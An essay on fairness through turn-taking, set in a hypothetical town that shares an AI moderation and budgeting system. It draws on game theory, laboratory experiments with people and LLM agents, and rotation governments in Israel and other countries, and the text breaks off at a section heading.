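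### What the system must remember

Most AI systems that make a series of decisions base each one on the current situation. Alamdari and colleagues argue that this is not enough for fairness over time, because the fair decision also depends on what happened before. The larger community might make the same request for a church roof twice, but its claim is much weaker the second time if it has won the last four rounds.

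The system therefore needs some memory, though not necessarily a full record. To check fairness every ten decisions, it needs a counter that goes from one to ten and starts again, along with whatever it uses to score each group. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a fixed amount of memory can track the groups' status only if that status has a limited number of possible values and a simple machine could work out the current value by reading the history in order. A count of all past wins fails this test because it can grow forever, although they note that this rarely matters in practice. The credit rule passes the test. With these three groups, the credits left after each payment are always multiples of 0.1 between −1 and 2, so the system can store three small numbers instead of the whole history.

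Alamdari and colleagues also tested how well a system could learn to be fair. In their simulation, a shop bakes one doughnut at a time for five customers, who are not always at the counter, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted. They gave the system a tally of who had received what. After each step, it learned both from what had happened and from what would have happened if the tally had been different. Over 100-step runs, it achieved higher Nash welfare than systems that learned with other kinds of memory.

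The town probably doesn't need a system that learns to take turns, because the operator can program the credit rule. Learning would be more useful where nobody knows in advance which group a decision will benefit. In either case, the operator should keep the credits outside the model, in a record that both communities can read. A moderation model that receives only a policy and a post has no information about who won yesterday, and replacing the model shouldn't erase a community's credits.

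### Decisions of unequal weight

Every rule so far gives a decision about a bench the same weight as a decision about a bridge. If A's turn happens to fall on the bridge and C's on the bench, the result will be unfair even though the turn counts are equal, because the bridge matters more.

The credit rule can handle this if the town agrees on weights. Suppose everyone accepts that the bridge matters as much as five ordinary decisions. The operator adds five times the usual shares, so A has 2.5 credits, B has 1.5 and C has 1. A makes the bridge decision, and the operator deducts 5 credits, leaving A with −2.5. The next five ordinary decisions go to B, C, B, C and B, which brings all three balances to zero. A has then made one decision worth five ordinary ones, while B has made three ordinary decisions and C has made two.

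Agreeing on the weights is much harder. Money offers a rough guide for the budget, but forum posts have no price, and the same decision may matter a lot to one group and hardly at all to another. More detailed ballots would only partly help. In *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026), voters rank the options in each round. These rankings show which options they prefer, but not which rounds matter most to them.

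Storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, address this more directly. Voters can save votes from decisions they care little about and cast them on decisions they care about more. A community that cast four votes on the bridge would have fewer left for everything else, so it would have a reason not to call every decision vital. Lackner and Maly object that voters must then plan well to get a fair result, whereas a perpetual voting rule should be fair without such planning. The need for planning would matter less in the town if each community had competent people to manage its votes, but a small, poorly organised group could easily waste them.

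Counting by decision also gives power to whoever defines a decision. If a group could bundle ten requests into one round during its own turn and split them into ten rounds during another group's, it would get far more than its share. The town should fix the size of a budget round before anyone knows whose turn it will be.

### Misreporting

If past losses earn future influence, a group has a reason to pretend that it lost. Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, call this free-riding and define it as falsely opposing an option that will win anyway. It can happen under the credit rule when the groups that approve an outcome split the credits charged for it. Suppose all three groups want to repair the town hall. If they say so, each gives back its share, all the credits stay at zero, and A takes the next contested decision. If C pretends to object, A and B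 give back the full amount between them. C then enters the next round with 0.4 credits, A with 0.375 and B with 0.225, so C takes a decision that should have gone to A.

Lackner and colleagues prove that free-riding can succeed under every rule in the two large families they study, except the one that maximises total satisfaction and ignores who has lost before. But free-riding can backfire. In one of their examples, a voter who free-rides changes the winners of later rounds and ends up satisfied by two decisions instead of three. In their simulations, free-riders gained more often than they lost, but the risk of losing was significant.

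They also show that working out whether free-riding will benefit a voter can be computationally hard, and that it requires knowing how everyone will vote on later issues. I don't expect this to protect the town, because the problem is very small, with only three groups and ten published budget rounds. Lackner and colleagues also warn that modern solvers can often handle problems that are hard in theory.

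A fixed rotation removes the incentive to lie. Borodin and Lueger study a rule in which voters take turns choosing in a set order, so only the voter whose turn it is can affect the result. They prove that this rule also comes close to proportional representation over many rounds. After ten full cycles, every group that agrees on enough decisions has at least ten-elevenths of what a standard test of proportionality would guarantee it. Several history-based rules remove the incentive to lie only for voters who care only about the current round. The town's communities will use the system for years, so that protection is probably too weak for them.

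Lackner and Maly call the same kind of rotation unacceptable because each round depends on a single voter's opinion. Their objection has less force when the "voter" is a community of thousands, but rotation can still be wasteful. If the larger community would be happy with either of two requests and the smaller community likes only the second, the system has no reason to fund the first. The operator could require the system to start with the options acceptable to the group whose turn it is and choose the one that the largest number of other residents accept. Groups would still seem to gain nothing by lying, as long as this choice didn't affect later turns.

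For the town, I would start with a published rotation, using the well-spaced order that the credit rule produces. I would add credits only if unequal decisions or wasted turns became a serious problem.

### When groups expect different things

So far the groups have differed in what they want. They may also differ in what they expect to happen, and this leads to a surprising conflict between efficiency and fixed turns.

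*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet to an even split, although one of them will get nothing.

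Their general result concerns Pareto-optimal policies, which nobody can improve for one party, by that party's own expectations, without making them worse for another. Such a policy maximises a weighted sum of what the parties want. Each party's weight starts at an agreed level, and the system then multiplies it by the probability that the party's beliefs assigned to what the system has since observed. The parties that predicted better therefore gain weight relative to the others. If the parties hold the same beliefs, their relative weights stay fixed.

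Suppose the town's larger community is 80% sure that leaving religious insults up will drive members off the forum, and the smaller community thinks the chance is only 20%. Their weights start at 60 and 40. If members leave, the larger community's weight becomes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the smaller one's becomes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, a ratio of about 86 to 14. A second forecast with the same probabilities and outcome would make it 96 to 4. If members stay, the ratio after the first forecast is instead about 27 to 73.

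The communities could make the same bet with turns. A fixed rotation gives one community six of the next ten turns and the other four. If whichever community forecast better took all ten instead, each would expect to get eight, so both would prefer the bet. They can't both be right, because their expectations add up to sixteen turns and there are only ten.

Fixed turns don't account for these bets, so they can't be efficient in Critch and Russell's sense whenever the groups' forecasts differ in this way. Even when the groups share beliefs, fixed weights differ from fixed turns. A system with fixed weights would let a community that cared mainly about the forum decide about the forum and one that cared mainly about the budget decide about the budget, while a rotation would give each decision to whichever community was next.

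I think the town should accept most of this inefficiency. The smaller community wanted turns as protection against losing everything, and a bet could take that protection away within a year. A community that was wrong about forum membership also still has an interest in housing and buses. Critch and Russell recognise part of the problem, noting that the benefits depend on the parties' willingness to honour the contract after the bets are settled. A community with 4% of the weight would have little reason to honour it.

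But they have a serious reason to care about efficiency. They hope companies or countries will share powerful AI systems instead of racing to build their own, and a shared system has to be attractive enough to join. A smaller bet could capture some of the benefit. If the larger community kept five guaranteed turns, the smaller one kept three, and the better forecaster took the remaining two, the larger would expect 6.6 turns and the smaller 4.6, and neither could lose more than one.

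## Would rivals keep to a rotation if they could break it?

The schedules described so far work only if each community gives up control when its turn ends. The town may have an outside authority that can force a handover, but rivals for a country's top office usually don't. A rotation is much safer if each side loses more by breaking it than by keeping to it. Whether a side does lose more depends mainly on what it can gain by resisting the handover.

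### A game in which turns enforce themselves

Suppose a regional government offers the town one grant a year, on condition that both communities back the same project. The larger community wants to restore the market hall, and the smaller one wants a bus station. If both back the same project, the community that prefers it gains 3 and the other gains 1, since either project brings in money and jobs. If they back different projects, the town gets no grant and both communities gain 0.

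Economists call this game the battle of the sexes, after an example of a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to see a ballet or a football match. In *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, Lau and Mui (2005) analyse what happens when the same two players play it repeatedly without being able to talk.

When the two communities play only once, both do badly. Each either insists on its own project or gives way. If one insists with probability q, the other gets 3(1 − q) on average by insisting and q by giving way. These are equal when q is 3/4, so in the equilibrium that treats both sides alike, each insists three times in four. They then fail to agree in ten cases out of sixteen, and in nine of those ten both insisted. Each gets 0.75 on average, which is less than the 1 it would get by losing every dispute peacefully.

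Repetition lets them do better. Lau and Mui study the following strategy:

1. Until the two sides first agree on a project, each decides at random whether to insist.
2. Once they agree, they alternate, so whoever gave way last time insists this time.
3. If either side breaks the pattern, both go back to playing every round as if it were the only one.

The value of this strategy depends on how much the communities care about the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90% as much as the same gain now, and a gain in two years for 81%. Lau and Mui state their results as a discounted average, which is the steady yearly gain that would be worth as much as the actual, uneven gains. By this measure, the strategy is worth about 1.81 to each community, compared with 0.75 for one-shot play. The most both could get under equal treatment is 2, and they fall slightly short because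 they take about two rounds on average to reach their first agreement.

The community whose turn it isn't has no reason to resist. If it gives way, it gets 1 this year, 3 next year and keeps alternating between the two, which is worth about 1.95. If it resists, both communities are insisting, so it gets 0 this year and an average of 0.75 afterwards, which is worth about 0.68. It loses 1 immediately by resisting, so the threat of a breakdown isn't needed to deter it. Lau and Mui prove that alternation is therefore stable however impatient the players are.

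The same reasoning makes a much less fair arrangement stable. If the larger community insisted every year, the smaller one would still get 1 by giving way and 0 by resisting, so it would give way every year. Lau and Mui acknowledge that their rotation is only one of many equilibria. They contrast it with a convention that the economist V. Bhaskar called "bourgeois", in which the side that wins first keeps winning forever. Stability alone is therefore not a reason to prefer turns, since a stable arrangement can also leave a persistent minority losing every time.

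### Why the shortest turns pay best

What favours turns in this game is the cost of settling who goes first. Under the bourgeois convention, the first agreement decides everything, so both sides have a strong reason to hold out. If they alternate every year, going first is worth only slightly more than going second, and they stop fighting over it sooner. Longer turns fall in between. With the same payoffs and discount factor, Lau and Mui's equations give these values:

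| Length of a turn | Going first | Going second | Chance that each side insists at the start | Value of the whole game to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 2.05 | 1.95 | 57% | 1.81 |
| 5 rounds | 2.26 | 1.74 | 77% | 1.69 |
| 10 rounds | 2.48 | 1.52 | 87% | 1.49 |
| First winner keeps every turn | 3.00 | 1.00 | 95% | 1.00 |

With ten-round turns, the communities need more than four rounds on average to reach their first agreement. If the first winner keeps every turn, they need about eleven rounds. That delay uses up nearly everything they could have gained beyond what the loser gets.

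All of this loss comes from the opening struggle, which the town could avoid by drawing lots for the first turn and publishing the schedule. Each community would then expect 2, whatever the length of a turn. So Lau and Mui's argument for short turns applies to rivals who have to establish a rotation themselves. A town with an operator who can set the schedule needs another reason to prefer short turns.

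The payoffs also make a clash the worst outcome for both sides, which may be false for the forum. The smaller community might prefer a stalemate with no moderation to a month under the larger community's rules. Lau and Mui (2011) extend their analysis to such cases in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*. Their alternating strategy is stable at any level of patience if players prefer giving way to a clash, but if they prefer a clash, it is stable only when they are patient enough.

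Keeping to a rotation takes more patience when the stalemate that would replace it is more comfortable. If a clash in the example were worth 1.5 to each side instead of 0, and breaking the rotation led to a permanent stalemate, giving way now in return for a turn next time would be worthwhile only with a discount factor above a third. If a clash were worth 1.9, nearly as much as the average of 2 from taking turns, the discount factor would have to be above 0.82.

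### When the holder can refuse to hand over

In both versions of the game, the other side can respond to a broken promise by refusing to give way. An office is different because its holder already has control and may be able to keep it. Politicians who had agreed to rotate an office have sometimes refused to leave when their turn ended.

Lau and Mui's game does not allow for this, but it would if the holder could refuse to hand over at the end of its turn. If the refusal succeeds, which happens with probability p, the holder gets 3 in every future round. If it fails, the arrangement collapses and the holder gets 0 from then on. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show which features of a rotation make refusal tempting.

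If the holder hands over and the rotation continues, it can expect

(l + d^m h) / (1 + d^m),

where h is what a side gets in each round of its own turn, l is what it gets in each round of the other's, d is the discount factor and m is the number of rounds in a turn. With one-round turns, this is (1 + 0.9 × 3)/(1 + 0.9), or about 1.95. Refusing is worth 3p on average, so it pays once p exceeds 1.95/3, or about 0.65. With ten-round turns, the holder has to wait ten rounds to regain control, so handing over is worth only about 1.52 and refusal pays once p exceeds about 0.51.

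The next table shows how this threshold moves when one assumption changes at a time. A higher number means a more stable rotation.

| Assumption | 1-round turns | 10-round turns |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| The other side's turn is worth 2 a round instead of 1 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| The other side's turn is worth nothing | 0.47 | 0.26 |
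| A failed refusal leaves the holder with 0.75 a round instead of 0 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| The holder sees an even chance that the other side will keep control when its turn ends | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Short turns help keep the rotation from being broken even if the schedule is already settled, but only when holders are fairly impatient. At a discount factor of 0.99, ten-round turns are almost as safe as one-round turns. A community that expects to live in the town for generations may be about that patient, but a politician who expects to retire soon is probably much less so.

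Making the other side's turn more bearable does more to secure the rotation than shortening turns. Cutting turns from ten rounds to one raises the threshold from 0.51 to 0.65. Doubling what a side gets during the other's turn, with turns still at ten rounds, raises it to 0.75. In the town, this could mean reserving some of the budget for whichever community is out of turn. Rotation is therefore least secure in disputes where people see the other side's policy as a grave wrong, because the other side's turn is worth nothing to them, or less than nothing.

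Whether the holder refuses to give up its turn also depends on the penalty for failure. If a failed attempt only put the schedule back on track, the holder would lose nothing by trying, and any chance of success would tempt it. The same is true if everyone is so relieved when the crisis ends that they offer the holder a new deal.

Distrust can end a rotation that both sides would otherwise keep. The last row assumes that if the other side keeps control, the holder gets 1 a round forever. A holder who was certain that the other side would keep control would refuse to hand it over if the chance of success were above a third. The other side can work this out and may then doubt that it will ever get its turn, which makes it more likely to refuse to give up control if it does.

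The calculation treats p as independent of turn length, which is too simple. A holder with ten years in charge has more time to appoint allies and rewrite procedures than one with a single year, so long turns probably raise p as well as lowering the threshold. But the shortest possible turn is not always the safest, because short turns mean more handovers, and some may fail for reasons unrelated to turn length. If each handover had a 1% chance of ending the rotation, ten handovers would end it about 10% of the time and a hundred would end it about 63% of the time.

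For the town, p depends on who controls the switch between policies. If a scheduled job changes the policy file on a server that neither community administers, a community would have to win over the operator to prolong its turn. If council staff from the larger community install each file by hand, they may be able to refuse the change just by ignoring a few emails. Changing who controls the switch would be easier than persuading either community to be more patient.

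### What people do in experiments

The theory predicts that rivals can keep taking turns, but they first have to think of it and then trust each other enough to begin. In *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues tested this with 24 pairs of people who chose between two roads at least 300 times. If both took the freeway, it was congested and each scored 0. If they took different roads, the freeway driver scored 300 and the other lost 100. If both took the side road, each lost 200. In any single round, the freeway scored more whatever the other person chose, but a pair that alternated would average 100 points each per round.

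Seventeen of the 24 pairs settled into lasting alternation. Only three pairs used turns longer than one round. Learning was often slow, and one pair that the paper presents as typical took about 220 rounds to start alternating steadily.

According to Helbing and colleagues, the delay arises because one driver has to take the side road first and lose 100 points, which achieves nothing if the other stays on the freeway. Most people in their first game found the pattern only by chance, even though the instructions said that everyone could average 100 points by varying their choices. People who had already learned to alternate did much better. When two successful pairs joined to play a four-person version, they quickly found a new rotation, whereas inexperienced players delayed it.

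Breaking a rotation did not always end it. In one pair, a participant left the pattern for a while to collect extra points, and the partner kept alternating without retaliating. Such patience keeps a rotation going, but it also lets the less scrupulous side take more than its share.

Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015), in *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games*, varied players' chance to talk and their temptation to break a rotation. In each condition, 16 pairs played 30 rounds and knew when the game would end. They counted a pair as taking turns after four switches in a row.

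| Game | If both insist | If one insists and the other gives way | Pairs taking turns without chat | Pairs taking turns with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clash is worst | 0 each | 20 and 10 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| A clash beats giving way slightly | 11 each | 20 and 10 | 11 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| A clash beats giving way by a lot | 11 each | 29 and 1 | 9 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

Under standard theory, purely self-interested players should never take turns in the last two games. Both should insist in round 30, because no later round is left for punishment. Since they will clash in round 30 whatever happens, insisting in round 29 can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Most pairs took turns anyway, and the size of the temptation made no statistically significant difference.

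Talking made the biggest difference, even though nothing the participants said was binding. In the pairs that failed without chat, one or both members usually insisted in at least three-quarters of the rounds, and a few people insisted in all 30. In nearly all of these pairs, one person tried early on to start alternating, and the other seems to have understood the offer and refused it.

Sibly and colleagues then had people play 14 rounds of the game with the strongest temptation with each of five successive partners. With chat, all 80 pairings took turns, though in 12 somebody refused to give way in the last round. Without chat, 45 of the 80 took turns. Last-round refusals in that group rose from two among the first 16 pairings to six among the last 16, perhaps because people were learning to cheat at the end, but the rise was not statistically significant.

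The researchers also sorted the participants by how they behaved across partners. Without chat, 13 of the 32 seemed willing to keep their side of the bargain to the end, seven seemed to cooperate only while it paid, six resisted taking turns altogether, and six were hard to classify. With chat, 21 seemed cooperative, five seemed purely self-interested, and nobody resisted taking turns. Chat apparently led people who had wanted to beat their partner to cooperate, but it had much less effect on people who only wanted money.

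How often players take turns varies between laboratories. Sibly and colleagues cite an experiment by Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers in which turns emerged in 93% of observations of a two-person game similar to the one where a clash is the worst outcome. They also cite Cason, Lau and Mui, who found that people with experience of taking turns were more likely to teach it to inexperienced partners.

The town's communities can talk to each other and write the rotation down, which gives them an advantage over most of these participants. The town should still avoid announcing a final turn. If everyone knew the town would replace the system next June, the community waiting during the last turn would have no future turns to protect, and so would have an incentive to break the rotation. A contract that renews by default would weaken that incentive.

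These experiments are weaker evidence about outright refusal. No participant could take the freeway for good, and a cheated partner could always retaliate in the next round. The stakes were also tiny in the road experiment, where 100 points were worth one cent. It is encouraging that people resisted taking an extra round, but a president deciding whether to leave office faces a much bigger temptation and weaker retaliation.

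### Short turns as a political institution

A few political scientists have proposed building short turns into a constitution. Durant and Weintraub (2014), in *How to make democracy self-enforcing after civil war*, start from a problem with peace agreements between rival leaders. A pact that fixes everything in advance can be credible when the leaders sign it but hard to adapt later, while one they can easily change may not reassure anyone at the time. Durant and Weintraub argue that the electoral institutions people usually recommend after civil wars force countries to choose between credibility and adaptability.

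*An institutional remedy for ethnic patronage politics* proposes an alternative called the turn-taking institution. After an election, a coalition broad enough to count as an inclusive supermajority governs for the whole term. If no coalition qualifies, the major coalitions alternate in short turns, each governing several times before the next election.

The proposal targets countries where leaders share the spoils of office along ethnic lines. When losing an election means losing everything for years, a leader has a strong reason to mobilise one group and exclude the others. Under the proposed rule, the losing coalition would be back in charge within the same term, so leaders would gain less by excluding people. The paper supports this with a decision-theoretic model in which the rule helps ordinary citizens coordinate on policies that benefit society as a whole.

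The rule makes taking turns the fallback if negotiation fails. With the earlier numbers, taking turns is worth 2 on average to each side, so they would govern jointly only if they could find a policy worth more than 2 to both. They would probably find one if a halfway policy satisfied most people on each side, and would rotate if it satisfied nobody. The town would not have to decide in advance which kind of dispute it had.

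Much depends on how broad a coalition must be. If the town set the threshold at 55%, the larger community could meet it alone and keep the system all year. With a two-thirds threshold, it would also need about a sixth of the smaller community's residents, whom it might win over with a few favours. Requiring substantial support within each community would be safer but would make joint control rarer.

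Durant, Weintraub and colleagues (2018), in *Trust in the executive*, tested short turns in the laboratory. They describe a "time horizon trilemma", in which a government must respond quickly to events, opposing leaders must build trust over several years, and their agreements must stay adaptable in the long run. Winner-takes-all rules and ordinary power-sharing each sacrifice some of these aims. Their alternative adapts the Roman Republic's system of two consuls, which lasted more than 400 years. Two opposing executives serve the same term and take short turns having the final say.

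Participants played games under one of four rules: winner-takes-all, required consensus, required turns, or both consensus and turns. The researchers concluded that turn-taking was a promising way out of the trilemma and presented the experiment as an initial estimate.

The design has a plausible advantage over a rotation with long turns. Both executives stay in government, so the one out of turn keeps its staff and information and can object quickly if the other overreaches. In the refusal game, the design should lower p and shorten the wait. It is hard to know how much of this advantage would remain outside a laboratory, where a leader might control the police or the courts. Short turns are also awkward for work that takes longer than a turn, such as building a bridge, because each executive could stop what the other had started.

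### Learning programs and language models

Each community could send an AI agent to negotiate over the budget or the forum rules on its behalf, and these agents would have to find a rotation and keep to it.

Simple learning agents do badly at taking turns. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied Q-learners, programs that keep a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. Between two and ten of them raced for a single prize. An agent that arrived alone took all of it. If several arrived together, they got small shares, and if all arrived at once, nobody got anything. The agents looked fair by standard measures but alternated worse than chance.

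On the researchers' main measure, perfect rotation scores 1. Two learners scored 0.32, while two agents that acted at random scored 0.49. Five learners scored 0.06, and five random agents scored 0.24. Ten learners that could see who had won the previous race did about as well as a group in which two agents alternated perfectly and the other eight never won.

The learners alternated better early in training, when they were still trying actions at random, and worse once they settled on what seemed to work. Part of the problem, Papadopoulos and colleagues think, is that an agent that gives way earns nothing at the time and benefits only if the others give way to it much later. This matches the refusal game, where turns are least stable when the other side's turn is worth nothing. The researchers caution that the result covers only agents that learn independently and cannot communicate.

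Early language models could fail to take turns even when the other player did. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds of the battle of the sexes with a simple program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option, so the two picked different options every other round. Changing the wording and the payoffs did not help.

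GPT-4 could recognise the pattern, however. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards. When they asked for a prediction before each of its own choices, it began to alternate in round 6. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this kind of prompting also made people more likely to believe they were playing with another person.

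GPT-4 is several generations old, and tests of newer models give mixed results. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports more than 19,000 ten-round games between copies of four small open-weight models. When the models could not exchange messages, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B changed their action in over 90% of rounds.

In the game Snowdrift, a player who insists while the other gives way gets 5, and the one who gives way gets 1. Both get 3 if both give way and 0 if both insist. Among the pairs in which both models switched every round, 88% of the Qwen pairs and 80% of the Granite pairs switched in step, giving way together in one round and clashing in the next instead of taking turns. Each player in these pairs averaged 1.5 per round, compared with the 3 they would have averaged by taking turns. An operator who looked at one agent's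 record would see perfect alternation and would have to compare both records to notice the failure.

When the models could exchange a one-sentence message before each round, switching across all four models fell from 64% of rounds to 19%, and average payoffs rose. The messages generally led the models to settle on a shared action rather than take turns. Talking helped the models as it did people, but Lorè and colleagues did not test the battle of the sexes, a game in which settling on one action means the same side always wins.

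*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) includes the battle of the sexes, but only for a single round, so the players could not take turns. Copies of the same model had to coordinate without messages. The commercially hosted models and several open-weight ones beat the standard game-theoretic benchmark in most types of game, but the open-weight models fell below it in the battle of the sexes.

Larger models also differ in how they behave near the end of a game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The models were fairly similar at coordination, with rates between 0.62 and 0.85. But in ten-round games where players gain by cheating, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, much like the people in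 the Tasmanian experiments who kept taking turns until they no longer gained from it.

This behaviour can change when a developer releases a new model. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's models became more cooperative over the same period. Models released since then may differ again. A community that replaced its negotiating agent during a rotation could therefore unintentionally change how reliably it kept its promises.

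The town should give such agents a rotation rather than leave them to discover one. It could give both agents the published schedule and a shared record of past turns, and let them bargain only over exceptions. It should also give neither agent the power to carry out a handover, so that an agent that refused to give up its turn could not keep it.

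## Do rival parties hand over when they share one term of office?

Rotation governments in parliamentary systems offer a test of the refusal game with real stakes. In these governments, rival parties form a coalition and agree that one party's leader will hand over the office of prime minister to another's before the next election. Parties usually do this after an election in which no party won enough seats to govern alone.

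Normally the first prime minister resigns on the agreed date, parliament or the head of state installs the second, and the first often becomes the deputy. No law forces the first leader to resign, or anyone to accept the successor after that. Israel tried to remove both risks in 2020 with a law under which the two leaders would swap posts automatically.

A single term usually has room for only one handover, which makes these deals harder to keep than an open-ended rotation. The leader who goes first has no later turn to lose, so even a modest chance of keeping the office can make it worthwhile to refuse the handover.

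| Deal | Who agreed, in order of turns | Handover due | Did it happen? | What broke or disturbed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1984 | Peres (Alignment), Shamir (Likud) | October 1986 | Yes | |
| Turkey, 1996 | Motherland and True Path parties, a year each | 1997 | No | The Constitutional Court annulled the government's confidence vote |
| Turkey, 1996 | Erbakan (Welfare), Çiller (True Path) | 1997 | No | Erbakan resigned, but the president appointed a third party's leader |
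| Mauritius, 2000 | Jugnauth, Bérenger | September 2003 | Yes | |
| Malaysia, 2018 | Mahathir, Anwar | After Anwar's release from prison | No | The government collapsed in early 2020 |
| Israel, 2020 | Netanyahu (Likud), Gantz (Blue and White) | November 2021 | No | No budget passed, so parliament dissolved |
| Ireland, 2020 | Martin (Fianna Fáil), Varadkar (Fine Gael) | December 2022 | Yes | |
| Israel, 2021 | Bennett (Yamina), Lapid (Yesh Atid) | August 2023 | Yes, in July 2022 | The coalition lost its majority, so Lapid was only a caretaker |
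| Romania, 2021 | Ciucă (National Liberals), Ciolacu (Social Democrats) | May 2023 | Yes, in June | Talks over ministries and a teachers' strike |
| Bulgaria, 2023 | Denkov (PP–DB), Gabriel (GERB) | March 2024 | No | The parties could not agree on the second cabinet |
| Romania, 2025 | Bolojan (National Liberals), a Social Democrat | April 2027 | No | The Social Democrats left in April 2026 |
| Ireland, 2025 | Martin (Fianna Fáil), Harris (Fine Gael) | November 2027 | Not yet due | |

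The second leader took office in five of the eleven deals that have ended. Parties in North Macedonia also made a deal in 2020, but it reserved the office for an ethnic Albanian for the last 100 days before an election, so it counts as rotation between communities.

### Israel's unwritten deal

Israel's 1984 election produced no clear winner, and the two largest blocs, the Labor-led Alignment and the right-wing Likud, agreed to govern together. Shimon Peres of the Alignment would serve first as prime minister, followed by Yitzhak Shamir of Likud. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, says the agreement rested on the goodwill of both sides and did not change the system of government. Legally, there were two ordinary governments in succession, with almost the same ministers.

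Shamir had very little protection while he waited. Peres had an Israeli prime minister's usual power to dismiss ministers, including Likud's, and he forced Likud's finance minister, Yitzhak Moda'i, to resign despite Shamir's objections. The coalition survived, and Shamir became prime minister on 20 October 1986. The two parties stayed in government together after the 1988 election, but without a rotation.

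### A constitutional deal with a gap in it

After three elections failed to settle who should govern, Benjamin Netanyahu of Likud and Benny Gantz of Blue and White signed a coalition agreement in April 2020. Under the three-year deal, Netanyahu would lead the government for the first 18 months and Gantz would take over in November 2021 (TheJournal.ie, 2020).

This time the parties put the rotation into a Basic Law, one of the laws that serve as Israel's constitution. Parliament would swear in both men at the start, one as prime minister and the other as "alternate prime minister", and they would swap on a fixed date. Al-Monitor (2020) reported that the aim was to put the process on "automatic pilot" so that Netanyahu could not back out.

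The law also protected the alternate while he waited. Each leader had his own bloc of ministers, and if one bloc was larger, the government had to weight votes so that the two blocs counted equally. The prime minister could not dismiss a minister from the alternate's bloc without the alternate's consent, which gave Gantz a protection that Shamir had lacked.

When the government formed, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, observed that hardly anyone thought Netanyahu would simply give up power after 18 months. Researchers from the Israel Democracy Institute objected for a different reason. They told parliament that lawmakers should not make personal and retroactive changes to the prime minister's legal status, as the institute reports in *The Alternative Government*.

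Gantz would take over if Netanyahu resigned, died or left parliament. But Israel's parliament, the Knesset, dissolves automatically if a new government misses its deadline for passing a budget. According to BICOM, a British research centre on Israel, a loophole in the coalition agreement would then let Netanyahu stay on as prime minister until a new government took office.

The coalition agreement required the government to pass budgets for 2020 and 2021 together. The Israel Democracy Institute judged that Gantz was almost sure to become prime minister once those budgets passed. Netanyahu's party held the finance ministry, and *Israeli government collapses, forcing 4th election in 2 years* (2020) reports that he refused to present a budget, in violation of the agreement. Meanwhile, the government was spending a twelfth of its 2018 budget each month during the pandemic. The Knesset extended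 the budget deadline from August to December, and dissolved when the government missed the new one.

The law gave Gantz's ministers equal votes in cabinet, so Likud could not outvote them. But those votes couldn't make the finance ministry produce a budget, and the government fell for lack of one.

Whether Netanyahu planned the collapse is disputed. Yohanan Plesner, the head of the Israel Democracy Institute, told reporters that Netanyahu had refused a budget to stay in power during his corruption trial. GZERO Media's *Is this the beginning of the end for Israel's Netanyahu?* adds that a new term might have let him pass a law giving himself immunity. Netanyahu therefore had an unusually strong motive to avoid the handover.

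The government's final days look less planned. Hoffman (2020), in *Netanyahu-Gantz gov't fails, Israel heads to polls*, reports that the two parties had agreed to extend the deadline again, but Gantz then made new demands and rebels in both parties defeated the bill. One of those demands, according to The Times of Israel's *Handful of rebel MKs surprise Netanyahu, Gantz with no votes*, was to close every loophole that would let Netanyahu avoid the handover. An election later in 2021, after most people had been vaccinated, might also have suited Netanyahu better. Most likely, he deliberately kept a way out of the agreement but didn't choose the day the government fell.

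After the election of March 2021, Netanyahu's opponents formed a government, and he left office on 13 June, five months before he was due to hand over to Gantz. Gantz never became prime minister, and Netanyahu returned to the post in December 2022.

### Closing the gap

The government that replaced Netanyahu's was also formed on an agreement to rotate the office of prime minister. Naftali Bennett's party, Yamina, had seven of the Knesset's 120 seats and Yair Lapid's Yesh Atid had 17, but the coalition needed Bennett, and Lapid offered him the first turn.

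The new coalition soon amended the Basic Law. The Jewish Press (2021) reports that the amendment passed by 61 votes to 2 and that it would make the alternate prime minister take over at once if the Knesset dissolved because no budget had passed. The alternate would also take over if the Knesset voted to dissolve itself in the first half of the term with the support of at least two of the prime minister's own members. Moshe Gafni, an opposition member, said the partners needed a law to "ensure one does not steal from the other". But The Jerusalem Post reports that they dropped a clause making Lapid prime minister if Bennett tried to join somebody else's government, and calls this a display of trust.

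The coalition lost its majority within a year. Bennett and Lapid agreed to dissolve the Knesset, which voted to do so on 30 June 2022, and Lapid became prime minister the next day. Under the schedule, he was due to take over in August 2023 and serve for more than two years. Instead, he served six months as a caretaker.

This is a limited success for the amended law. Netanyahu stayed in office through the election that followed his government's collapse in 2020, but Bennett handed the office to Lapid when their government collapsed in 2022. Bennett might have done so without the law, since he and Lapid were on much better terms than Netanyahu and Gantz. No wording of the law could have guaranteed Lapid the two years he had bargained for, because a rotation within one government can't last longer than that government.

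### Why Israel repealed the law

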